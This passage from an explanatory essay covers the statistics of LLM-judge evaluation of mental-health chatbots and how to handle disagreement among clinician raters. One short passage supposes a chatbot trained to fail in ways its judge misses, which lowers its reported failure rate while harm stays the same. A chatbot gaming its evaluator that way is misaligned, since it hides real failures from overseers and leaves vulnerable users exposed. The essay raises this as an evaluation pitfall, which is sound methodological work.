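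| Harmful conversations rated by experts | Harmless conversations rated by experts | 95% confidence interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% to 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0% to 6.6% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.7% to 4.0% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.5% to 3.4% |

An evaluator with 100 cases of each kind therefore gains almost nothing from finding 900 more harmful ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a different task, in which GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from scientific peer reviews as similar or not. Its calibration set had 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs. That many may be enough when similar pairs are common, but would be far too few to measure a failure rate of 2%.

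Harmful conversations are also hard to collect. Experts would have to read about 5,000 random conversations to find 100, so evaluators may instead use deliberately provoked failures, which may be more blatant than ordinary ones. If the judge catches 80% of the provoked failures but only 40% of ordinary ones, it will flag 5.7% of conversations, and the corrected estimate will be 0.9%, less than half the true rate. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error.

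The expert ratings may be more useful without the judge. If experts rated 2,100 randomly chosen conversations, as many as in the last row of the table, and found 42 harmful, the interval for the harm rate would be 1.5% to 2.7%. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to improve on human ratings alone, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

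When failures are rare, a judge must be much more accurate to be useful. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, derive a condition for when a judge makes it easier to show that a failure rate is below a safety limit. For a chatbot that fails in 2% of conversations and a limit of 3%, their condition implies that a judge with 80% sensitivity helps only if its specificity is above about 99.5%. At 95% specificity, even perfect sensitivity would not make the judge helpful. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

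### When the judge errs more on one chatbot

A judge may wrongly flag one chatbot's style more often than another's, so evaluators can be misled if they measure its error rates once and apply them to every chatbot, as they often want to do. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.95 for chatbot A, which fails in 4% of conversations, and 0.93 for chatbot B, which fails in 2%. The judge flags 8.0% of A's conversations and 8.5% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 4.0% for A and 4.6% for B, so B still looks worse even though it is safer, and by a slightly larger margin than before the correction.

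The correction enlarges the mistake because it divides by J. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in specificity, experts would need to rate about 2,200 harmless conversations from each chatbot.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme reversal when two models answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

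Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a sign that the comparison may be unfair, but the comparison can also be unfair when the difference is small. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, yet applying the same correction to both put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

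### Many judge scores and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores every conversation, and experts rate a small random sample. In the basic version, the evaluator subtracts the judge's rate on the sample from the experts' rate and adds the difference to the judge's overall rate. If the judge flags 6.5% of all conversations and 6.5% of the sample, and experts find harm in 2.0% of the sample, the estimate is 6.5 + (2.0 − 6.5) = 2.0%.

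The basic version can be less precise than the experts' ratings alone, because a poor judge adds noise. A tuned version starts from the experts' rate and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose experts find harm in 2.5% of their sample, and the judge flags 7.5% of that sample but only 6.5% of all conversations. The sample probably has a higher share of harmful conversations than the full set. The best weight for this judge's adjustment is about 0.24, so the estimate is 2.5 − 0.24 × (7.5 − 6.5), or about 2.3%.

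The table shows the expected margins of error when experts rate 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations at random.

| Method | Estimate centers on | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 6.5% | ±0.5 |
| Experts' ratings alone | 2.0% | ±0.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0% | ±2.0 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | ±1.5 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | ±0.8 |

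The raw score has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is wrong on average. An evaluator who publishes it with an ordinary confidence interval will seem more certain than one who uses any of the valid methods.

Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works if harm is more common in the expert-rated set than in the conversations being scored, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs a representative expert-rated sample. If half the expert-rated conversations were harmful, its basic version would put this chatbot's failure rate at 14%.

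*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using the expert ratings to rule out implausible error rates. This method introduces a small bias but reduces random error. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when items were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

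### How many expert ratings can a judge save?

The margins in the table reflect a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when experts rate a random sample, no unbiased method can stretch their ratings by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In the running example, ρ² is 0.18 and the factor is 1.22. With unlimited judge scores, 1,000 expert ratings would be worth at most about 1,220.

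Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the chatbot's replies. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of expert ratings. They were considering new models more capable than their judges, but the condition also holds for a safe chatbot and an ordinary judge. Here the chatbot is safe in 98% of conversations, while the judge is right about 94.7% of them. Quadrupling the effective number of ratings would require a judge that made at most half as many errors as the chatbot had failures, or errors in at most 1% of conversations.

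In their tests on general knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets the condition. The factor can exceed the limit with a better judge. If the specificity in the example rose to 99.5%, the maximum factor would be about 2.5.

A judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank two chatbots in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on 94.7% of conversations, its reported rate could be up to 5.3 percentage points too high for one chatbot and 5.3 points too low for the other. Without more information about the judge's errors, the ranking is certain to be correct only if the reported rates differ by more than 10.6 points.

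### Choosing which transcripts experts read

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes that experts rate a random sample. An evaluator can do better by choosing which transcripts the experts rate, as long as every transcript has a known chance of selection and the estimate gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen.

In the example, a quarter of the flagged conversations are harmful, compared with 1 in 234 of the cleared ones. The most efficient way to use 1,000 expert ratings is to sample about 314 conversations from the flagged group and 686 from the cleared group, then weight each group by its true size. This reduces the margin of error from 0.9 points to about 0.6. A simple random sample would need around 2,400 ratings to match that. But experts would expect to find only about three harmful conversations among the 686 cleared ones, so the estimate of how many the judge missed would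 still be rough. If they read only flagged conversations, they could find at most 160 of the 200 harmful ones.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) gives a formula for planning studies that combine expert ratings with judge scores, and names mental health safety audits as one use. If the judge's scores explain 70% of the variance in expert ratings, 65 expert ratings and 2,000 judge scores are as informative as 200 expert ratings alone. In the paper's running example, the judge explains only 18% of the variance, so matching 1,000 expert ratings would take about 830 expert ratings plus 10,000 judge scores. Kim also recommends more expert review for the kinds of items the judge predicts poorly. This reduced the number of expert ratings needed by up to 12.9% when the judge's accuracy differed greatly between two groups of items, but by barely 2% when it differed moderately.

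In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) give each item a chance of expert review proportional to the judge's expected error. In one comparison of two chatbots, they reached the same precision with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the "expert" in that test was a more expensive language model, and this method was only slightly better than random sampling unless some items were clearly harder for the judge than others.

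The method also depends on knowing where the judge is likely to be wrong, and the judge's stated confidence may not help identify those cases. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested a judge by having it predict the results of rolling weighted dice from written descriptions. The judge's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the descriptions gave no information about the weighting, but only 15 when they gave nearly complete information and its predictions were almost perfect.

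Lail also separates two sources of uncertainty about an item: the judge may lack information about how experts would rate it, or the experts may disagree with each other. Further ratings reduce only the first. On sentence pairs that 100 people had labeled, requesting more labels for the items with the most uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error than requesting them for the items with the highest total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well. For counseling transcripts, this suggests not spending most of the budget on cases like the sleepless woman's, where another opinion is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. But those cases must keep some chance of selection, or the failure rate will describe only the conversations on which clinicians agree.

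### Which claims survive?

An imperfect judge can usually still detect large differences between chatbots. If one chatbot fails in 30% of conversations and another in 2%, the judge in the example would flag 27.5% and 6.5% of their conversations. To reverse that order, it would have to wrongly flag more than 26% of the safer chatbot's harmless conversations.

The score can also show the right direction of change over time if the judge, its prompt and the test conversations stay the same. If the true failure rate halves from 4% to 2%, the reported rate falls from 8.0% to 6.5%, which correctly indicates an improvement but makes it look like a 19% reduction. The judge's error rates must stay the same too, and they may not if the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that judge. If the chatbot learns to fail in ways the judge misses and sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.50, the reported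 rate falls from 8.0% to 6.8% even though the true rate is still 4%.

Rankings of chatbots with similar scores are much less reliable, since a two-point difference in specificity was enough to reverse the order of chatbots A and B. A raw score also can't show that a chatbot fails in fewer than 1% of conversations, because this judge would flag about 5% even if the chatbot never failed.

Rare harms are the hardest to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that harmful replies too rare to appear in ordinary tests can still occur once a model has many users. If a chatbot seriously fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations contain 100 such failures. The judge would flag 80 of them, along with about 50,000 harmless conversations. Even if experts read 3,000 random conversations and found no failures, they could conclude with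 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000.

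## What should count as correct when experts disagree?

The correct answer depends on why the experts disagree. If one clinician overlooked a sentence in the transcript, the others can correct the mistake. If two clinicians read the same sentence but hold different views about what a chatbot owes its users, somebody has to choose a standard. Evaluators who just combine the ratings are also choosing a standard, often without realizing it.

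In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of them a 2. Suppose one of those 163 replies advises the user to see a doctor and doesn't claim to be therapy, but never mentions that it comes from an AI. That is enough for A, but C wants an explicit reminder that the chatbot is not a professional, as the two explained in interviews. If a reply needs at least a 3 to pass, this one passes with A's score and fails with C's.

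### Mistake or principle?

The simplest check is to have both psychiatrists rate the reply again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier scores. If A's 4 becomes a 2, the original disagreement may have been noise. Jafari and colleagues collected no repeat ratings, so they can't rule this out.

A stable difference between raters across many replies suggests that they apply different standards but doesn't prove it. C gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, so C would have given a 2 to most of the replies A scored 4, almost regardless of their content. C may have been applying a strict principle, scoring low out of habit, or reading the scale in a particular way, since its descriptions of 2 and 4 each partly fit these replies.

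An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by adding one sentence to the reply saying that the chatbot is an AI and not a professional, then mixing the new version in with other replies and collecting new ratings. If C's score rises sharply and A's barely changes, C is applying the principle described in the interview. If C still gives a 2, that principle doesn't explain the score.

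Raters' reasons are more informative if they write them down before they hear anyone else's. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *PrivacyAlign* to study whether AI agents reveal private information. Annotators first rated each response and explained their ratings in writing. They then saw an AI-generated summary of the information in the response, which made no judgment about privacy, and could revise their answers. This let annotators correct a rating if they had overlooked a medical detail, but gave them no reason to change it if they thought sharing that detail was fine. In the finished dataset, pairs of annotators still disagreed on whether a response leaked private information in about 22% of cases.

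Clinicians could do the same with a list of facts about the reply, such as that it recommends a doctor and doesn't mention being an AI. If A had assumed there was a disclaimer, A's score should fall. If neither psychiatrist changes a score, they probably disagree about the standard. They should revise their scores privately, because a junior clinician who gives way to a senior colleague in a meeting may not have changed her mind.

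A single rater may also be uncertain, choosing a 4 but considering a 2 equally reasonable under the rubric. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise because the rater lacks context or the rubric defines a quality incompletely. Raters can't report it on a form that accepts only one answer.

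### Averages and majorities

The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3. Under the rubric, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is still slightly too directive. This reply has no disclaimer, so a 3 doesn't describe it. There is a majority only if psychiatrist B also chooses a 2 or a 4, and if B chooses anything from 2 to 4, the median is B's score. Both the majority and the median therefore depend heavily on who the third rater is.

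Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice because it determines which errors a chatbot makes and who bears the risk. Strict boundaries may stop people from relying too heavily on a chatbot but can drive away those who have little access to professional care. Looser boundaries may keep people talking but leave them confused about the chatbot's role.

Still, a developer often needs a single label, and averaging ratings reduces the effect of careless errors. A majority vote by a large panel also shows what most clinicians like those on the panel think, which is useful even if they are wrong. The evaluator can limit the vote to the real dispute by recording the facts separately and asking raters only whether a missing disclaimer should fail the reply.

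Statistical models can account for differences in strictness. *STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates each rater's pattern of strictness and each item's ambiguity instead of reducing the ratings to hard labels. A crude version subtracts each rater's average score from their ratings. A's 4 is then 0.2 above A's usual score for boundaries, and C's 2 is 0.1 below C's, so both psychiatrists appear to rate the reply as fairly typical. This adjustment helps rank chatbots, but it can't show whether a typical reply is good enough, which is what A and C disagree about.

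### Discussion, a senior rater or a formal vote

Many studies settle disagreements by having the raters talk or by asking a senior colleague to decide. The senior colleague's label is one more opinion, given more authority than the others. A senior psychiatrist who thinks like A will give the reply a 4, and one who thinks like C will give it a 2.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can resolve such cases, because they think more discussion could produce conformity without settling a conflict of values. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct answer, but psychiatrist B remarked, "There's no blood test for a good response."

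These objections are stronger against adjudicators who decide individual cases than against those who write general rules. Jafari and colleagues say that adjudication would require one psychiatrist to abandon a clinical philosophy. But C could apply a published rule while considering it too lenient, just as judges can apply a law they would have voted against. Discussion is also a good way to find overlooked facts and badly worded criteria.

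If evaluators review only the cases where an LLM judge and a clinician disagree, the judge's apparent accuracy can rise but never fall. Suppose the two agree on 80 of 100 yes/no ratings. A senior clinician reviews the other 20 and sides with the judge on ten, so the judge's apparent accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If she had also reviewed the 80 agreed ratings, she might have overturned eight of them, and the judge would then match her on only 82 of the 100.

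In medicine, a reference standard is the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021) explains that what qualifies as one depends on expert opinion and practice. Medical researchers use the term "discrepant resolution" for rechecking only the cases where a test and the reference standard disagree. A draft of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on diagnostic tests called this method alone inadequate for evaluating a test against an imperfect standard, according to *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* in the trade publication The Gray Sheet. The final version, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), covers common inappropriate practices and gives this one special attention, as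 The Gray Sheet's *FDA diagnostics guidance* reports. The same arithmetic applies to chatbot judges, so a senior clinician should review a random sample of the ratings on which the judge and the first clinician agreed, as well as those on which they disagreed.

The Delphi method is a more formal way to seek consensus. Panelists rate statements anonymously over several rounds, see a summary of the group's answers after each round, and can change their own. The organizers decide beforehand how much agreement counts as consensus. They would ask the panel whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI when it discusses mental health, rather than ask for a score for our reply. The reply would fail if the panel agreed that a chatbot must do this, and pass if the panel agreed that it need not. If the panel reached no consensus, the rule would remain contested.

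Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to senior colleagues, but panelists may still drift toward the majority because they see its answers. The threshold for consensus is also arbitrary. If 14 of 20 panelists support a rule, it passes at 70% but not at 75%. The result depends on whom the organizers choose for the panel, and a group of psychiatrists like C would probably reach a different consensus from a group like A. The method is most useful if the organizers publish the votes and the dissenting reasons, and accept a lack of consensus as a legitimate result.

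### Harmful if any rater says so

Another option is to fail a reply if any qualified rater finds it harmful. This rule appeals to people who think missing a dangerous reply is far worse than raising a false alarm. The table shows the rule's downside for 10,000 replies, 200 of them truly harmful. Each rater is assumed to catch 80% of harmful replies, clear 95% of harmless ones, and make errors independently of the others.

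| Rule | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Any of three raters | 198 | 1,398 | 12% |
| Any of six raters | 200 | 2,596 | 7% |
| At least two of three | 179 | 71 | 72% |
| All three | 102 | 1 | 99% |

Counting a reply as harmful if any of three raters flags it, rather than relying on one rater, finds 38 more harmful replies but adds 908 false alarms. Adding raters also makes the standard stricter, so a chatbot could look more dangerous just because an evaluator expanded the panel from three to six. Raters tend to overlook some of the same things, so extra raters would catch fewer new cases than the table shows.

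When raters differ on principle, this rule lets the strictest one decide. Our reply fails because of C's score, and at least 332 of the 360 replies in the study fail for the same reason, regardless of A's and B's scores. With so many failures, a developer would learn little about which chatbot handles boundaries better.

The rule makes more sense for deciding which replies need another look. If a flag only means that a second clinician reads the reply, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. That defense doesn't apply when a flag makes the chatbot break off a supportive conversation. Jafari and colleagues point out that such overreactions may do the most harm to people who have few other sources of help.

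### Keeping every rating

An evaluator can also keep all the ratings and report how they are spread. Suppose that 60% of clinicians would pass our reply. One LLM judge gives it a 60% chance of passing, and another gives it 100%. If the label is simply "pass", the second judge gets a perfect score and the first scores lower, even though the first matches the clinicians' split exactly. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues for scoring models against probabilities instead, and notes that researchers have already adapted common accuracy measures to do this.

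Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, show that a single label can hide a lot of uncertainty about the correct answer. They studied models that choose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Dermatologists had listed and ranked possible diagnoses for each case, and earlier evaluations combined these lists into one top diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many sets of labels compatible with the dermatologists' rankings. The top diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases, and a model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which set of plausible labels they used.

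A single label can also make a model's stated confidence misleading. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested a method that lists enough possible diagnoses to reach a chosen success rate. They calibrated it on voted labels with a target of 72%, but it fell short by 10% on average when they checked the lists against the experts' own annotations.

More or better-trained raters can reduce the uncertainty that comes from poor labeling, but they can't supply information missing from the photograph. Some dermatologists thought one lesion might be a benign hemangioma, and others suspected melanoma. The patient has one condition or the other, and further tests could show which. But no further test of our reply would show whether a disclaimer was necessary, so a 60% pass rate among clinicians wouldn't mean there is a 60% chance that A is right.

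Small panels also measure the spread of opinion poorly. If 60% of clinicians would pass the reply, three clinicians chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time. *DICES Dataset* (2023) is a larger collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, made by a demographically varied group of people. According to *SimBench* (2025), which uses some of the data, one part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question. With 72 randomly chosen raters, the margin of error for a 60% share would be about 11 percentage points. Jafari and colleagues cite the dataset as evidence that demographic factors predict disagreement about safety, so a single safety score partly reflects who did the rating.

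Publishing the spread of ratings lets a developer, a regulator or a hospital decide openly how much objection is too much, and lets others apply a different limit to the same ratings. It doesn't by itself settle whether the developer should change the reply.

### Letting raters give more than one answer

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose four of ten clinicians consider only a pass reasonable for our reply, three consider only a fail reasonable, and three consider both reasonable. If they all have to choose one answer, between three and six will fail the reply, depending on how the last three choose. If they can select both, the evaluator learns that six consider a fail reasonable and seven consider a pass reasonable. A crisis service might reject any reply for which at least half of clinicians consider a fail reasonable,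 while a service for everyday stress might require a larger share.

You can't tell from a rater's single answer whether they thought both "yes" and "no" were reasonable, unless the instructions tell raters how to handle such cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations of underlying opinions could have produced the same single answers. They prefer to solve this by writing complete instructions, for example by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable.

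Guerdan and colleagues compared their method of choosing an LLM judge with the usual one, which favors judges that agree with single answers. They used 11 rating tasks covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected by theirs. On a toxicity task, the best judge by their method ranked second to last by the usual one.

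These experiments show how large the problem could be, but they don't measure its size in counseling. None of the tasks involved therapy. The researchers also had no human data on which answers people considered reasonable, so they inferred this from single answers, under a range of assumptions based on how language models responded.

Asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable also takes more effort, and a rater who marks them all provides no information. But the evaluator doesn't need these ratings for every reply. In the experiments, about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

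### Declared outlooks and chosen juries

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical framework before they start rating. Evaluators would then publish scores for each framework. On boundaries, every reply passes under psychiatrist A's scores, but at most 28 of 360 pass under psychiatrist C's. The average of all three psychiatrists' scores, 3.2, doesn't show that difference.

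It may be hard to find categories that predict people's ratings. A, B and C all described their theoretical orientation as biopsychosocial, though C also listed a cultural orientation, and all three used cognitive behavioral therapy. A standard questionnaire about schools of therapy could therefore have missed the differences that came out in the interviews. Raters' answers to questions about specific policies, such as whether a chatbot must always disclose that it is an AI, would probably predict the boundaries scores better. Evaluators should also ask whether raters approve of using chatbots for mental health support at all, since Jafari and colleagues think such attitudes influenced the ratings.

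Each outlook also needs several raters, so the evaluator can check whether raters who share an outlook agree with each other more than with everyone else. If they don't, the supposed outlooks are only the habits of individual raters.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that goes further and lets a developer choose whose opinions count. The developer assigns seats on a jury to people with chosen characteristics. A model trained on individual raters' past labels then predicts how each juror would rate a new item. The system repeatedly draws juries with the chosen composition, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median of those averages.

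For our reply, a jury of eight people like A and four like C would give an average of 3.3, a pass. Four like A and eight like C would give 2.7, a fail. A developer could therefore pick the jury that favors its product. The model may also predict poorly for groups that supplied few ratings, so including a group on the jury doesn't guarantee that its actual views will count.

But every study that uses a panel has to choose who is on it, and most don't explain how a different choice would change the results. Jury learning at least makes the choice visible. To prevent abuse, the developer should fix the jury's composition before seeing any results, then show how the results change with other plausible juries.

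### Clients and people with lived experience

Patients, caregivers and peer support workers may judge a reply differently from psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues argue that relying only on clinicians gives one group the power to settle the conflict over values without removing it. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI might seem dismissive to one user but be necessary for another who has begun to treat it as a doctor.

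Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment helps define what counts as a privacy violation, because privacy depends on social expectations. The same is partly true of a dismissive or intrusive reply. If the sleepless woman felt dismissed, a clinician who calls the wording warm hasn't shown that she is wrong about how it felt.

But clients can't reliably judge everything. A client may like a reply that encourages a dangerous delusion, and the people who volunteer to rate chatbots may not include those whom chatbots have harmed most. Evaluators can therefore ask clients about what they are in a position to know, such as whether the reply felt respectful, whether they understood what they were talking to, and whether they would have continued the conversation. Evaluators should report these answers separately from clinicians' judgments, because a client's sense of being respected doesn't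 cancel out a clinician's concern about a missed suicide risk.

### The case for a fixed public standard

The alternative to preserving disagreement is to publish one standard and apply it to everyone, which VERA-MH comes close to doing. In a conversation about suicide, under its rubric, our reply would get the middle rating for the missing disclosure whether A or C read it.

With a fixed standard, developers know in advance what their chatbots have to do. Evaluators can compare chatbots, or this year's version with last year's, without wondering whether a change of panel explains the difference. People who object to a rule can challenge it in public, which is harder to do with the average of several undisclosed opinions. A written rule can also combine concerns that averaging opinions would obscure. For example, it could require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when mental health first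 comes up, but not to repeat the reminder in every message.

Jafari and colleagues worry that a false consensus would erase legitimate professional views. They also doubt that one outlook can suit every setting. A crisis hotline could give more weight to clinicians whose approach fits its work, but a general-purpose chatbot's next user could be casually curious about coping strategies or in acute danger. They regard adapting the standard during a conversation as an unsolved problem.

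Disagreement among experts is a good argument against calling any one standard the truth, but a weaker one against having a standard. Drivers disagree about what speed is safe, yet a road still needs one limit. A developer also has to choose how its chatbot behaves, even if that behavior varies with the situation. The greater danger is that a standard will stay in force after the evidence no longer supports it, or that developers will train chatbots to add a sentence the standard requires without making them any safer. The standard therefore needs version numbers, scheduled reviews and a public record of objections. A fixed rule is better for deciding whether a chatbot passes, while the original ratings are more useful for deciding whether to change the rule.

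### A working procedure

Before anyone rates a transcript, the evaluator should divide broad scales such as boundaries into observable facts and judgments, and write a rule for what follows from the facts, for example when a disclaimer is missing. The evaluator should publish who chose the rule, their reasons and the main argument against it. The evaluator should also settle the pass mark, the panel and the method of combining ratings before any chatbot's results are known. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) similarly recommends in its checklist that researchers address known ambiguities in their labeling instructions.

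Raters would first answer a few questions about policy, then rate the replies independently and give brief reasons. After a few weeks, they would rate perhaps a tenth of the replies again without seeing their earlier scores. When two raters disagree, both would receive a neutral list of facts and could revise their scores in private. For about 100 replies, they would also mark every rating they considered reasonable. The evaluator could then treat a disagreement as an oversight if it disappears once the raters see the facts, as noise if the raters score the same reply differently the second time, and as contested if they keep different scores for different reasons.

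The published results should include agreement on each criterion for each chatbot, because raters may agree about one chatbot and not another. In the psychiatrists' study, disagreement about boundaries was greatest for GPT-5's replies and smallest for Llama's. Jafari and colleagues want every study to report reliability and to disclose which expert perspectives shaped a system. They also suggest using ordinary averages only for qualities on which experts agree well enough. None of their own eight scales meets the threshold they cite, an ICC of 0.40.

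The evaluator should base the main result on the rule chosen in advance, and also report the results under the strictest and most lenient defensible rules and the share of replies that remain contested. The surgical checklist also recommends testing how much uncertain labels affect the results. The disagreement matters little to the decision if a chatbot passes under every reasonable rule, but the evaluator should tell readers if it passes only under A's standard.

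An evaluator who compares an LLM judge with the panel should call the result agreement with the panel, not accuracy. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* cites a 2021 argument for doing this when the standard is subjective. Researchers who evaluate medical tests without a reference standard similarly report positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity.

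Jafari and colleagues propose treating disagreement as a sign that a reply needs human review or that the chatbot should act more cautiously. In live use, no panel will have rated the reply yet, so a model would have to predict which replies clinicians would dispute. Clinicians should read those replies, any reply that one rater or judge considers immediately dangerous, and a random sample of the replies that everyone cleared. They can correct factual mistakes right away. If they find another reply like the one that divided A and C, they should apply the current rule and refer the dispute to the people responsible for the standard, because another clinician's score wouldn't settle it.
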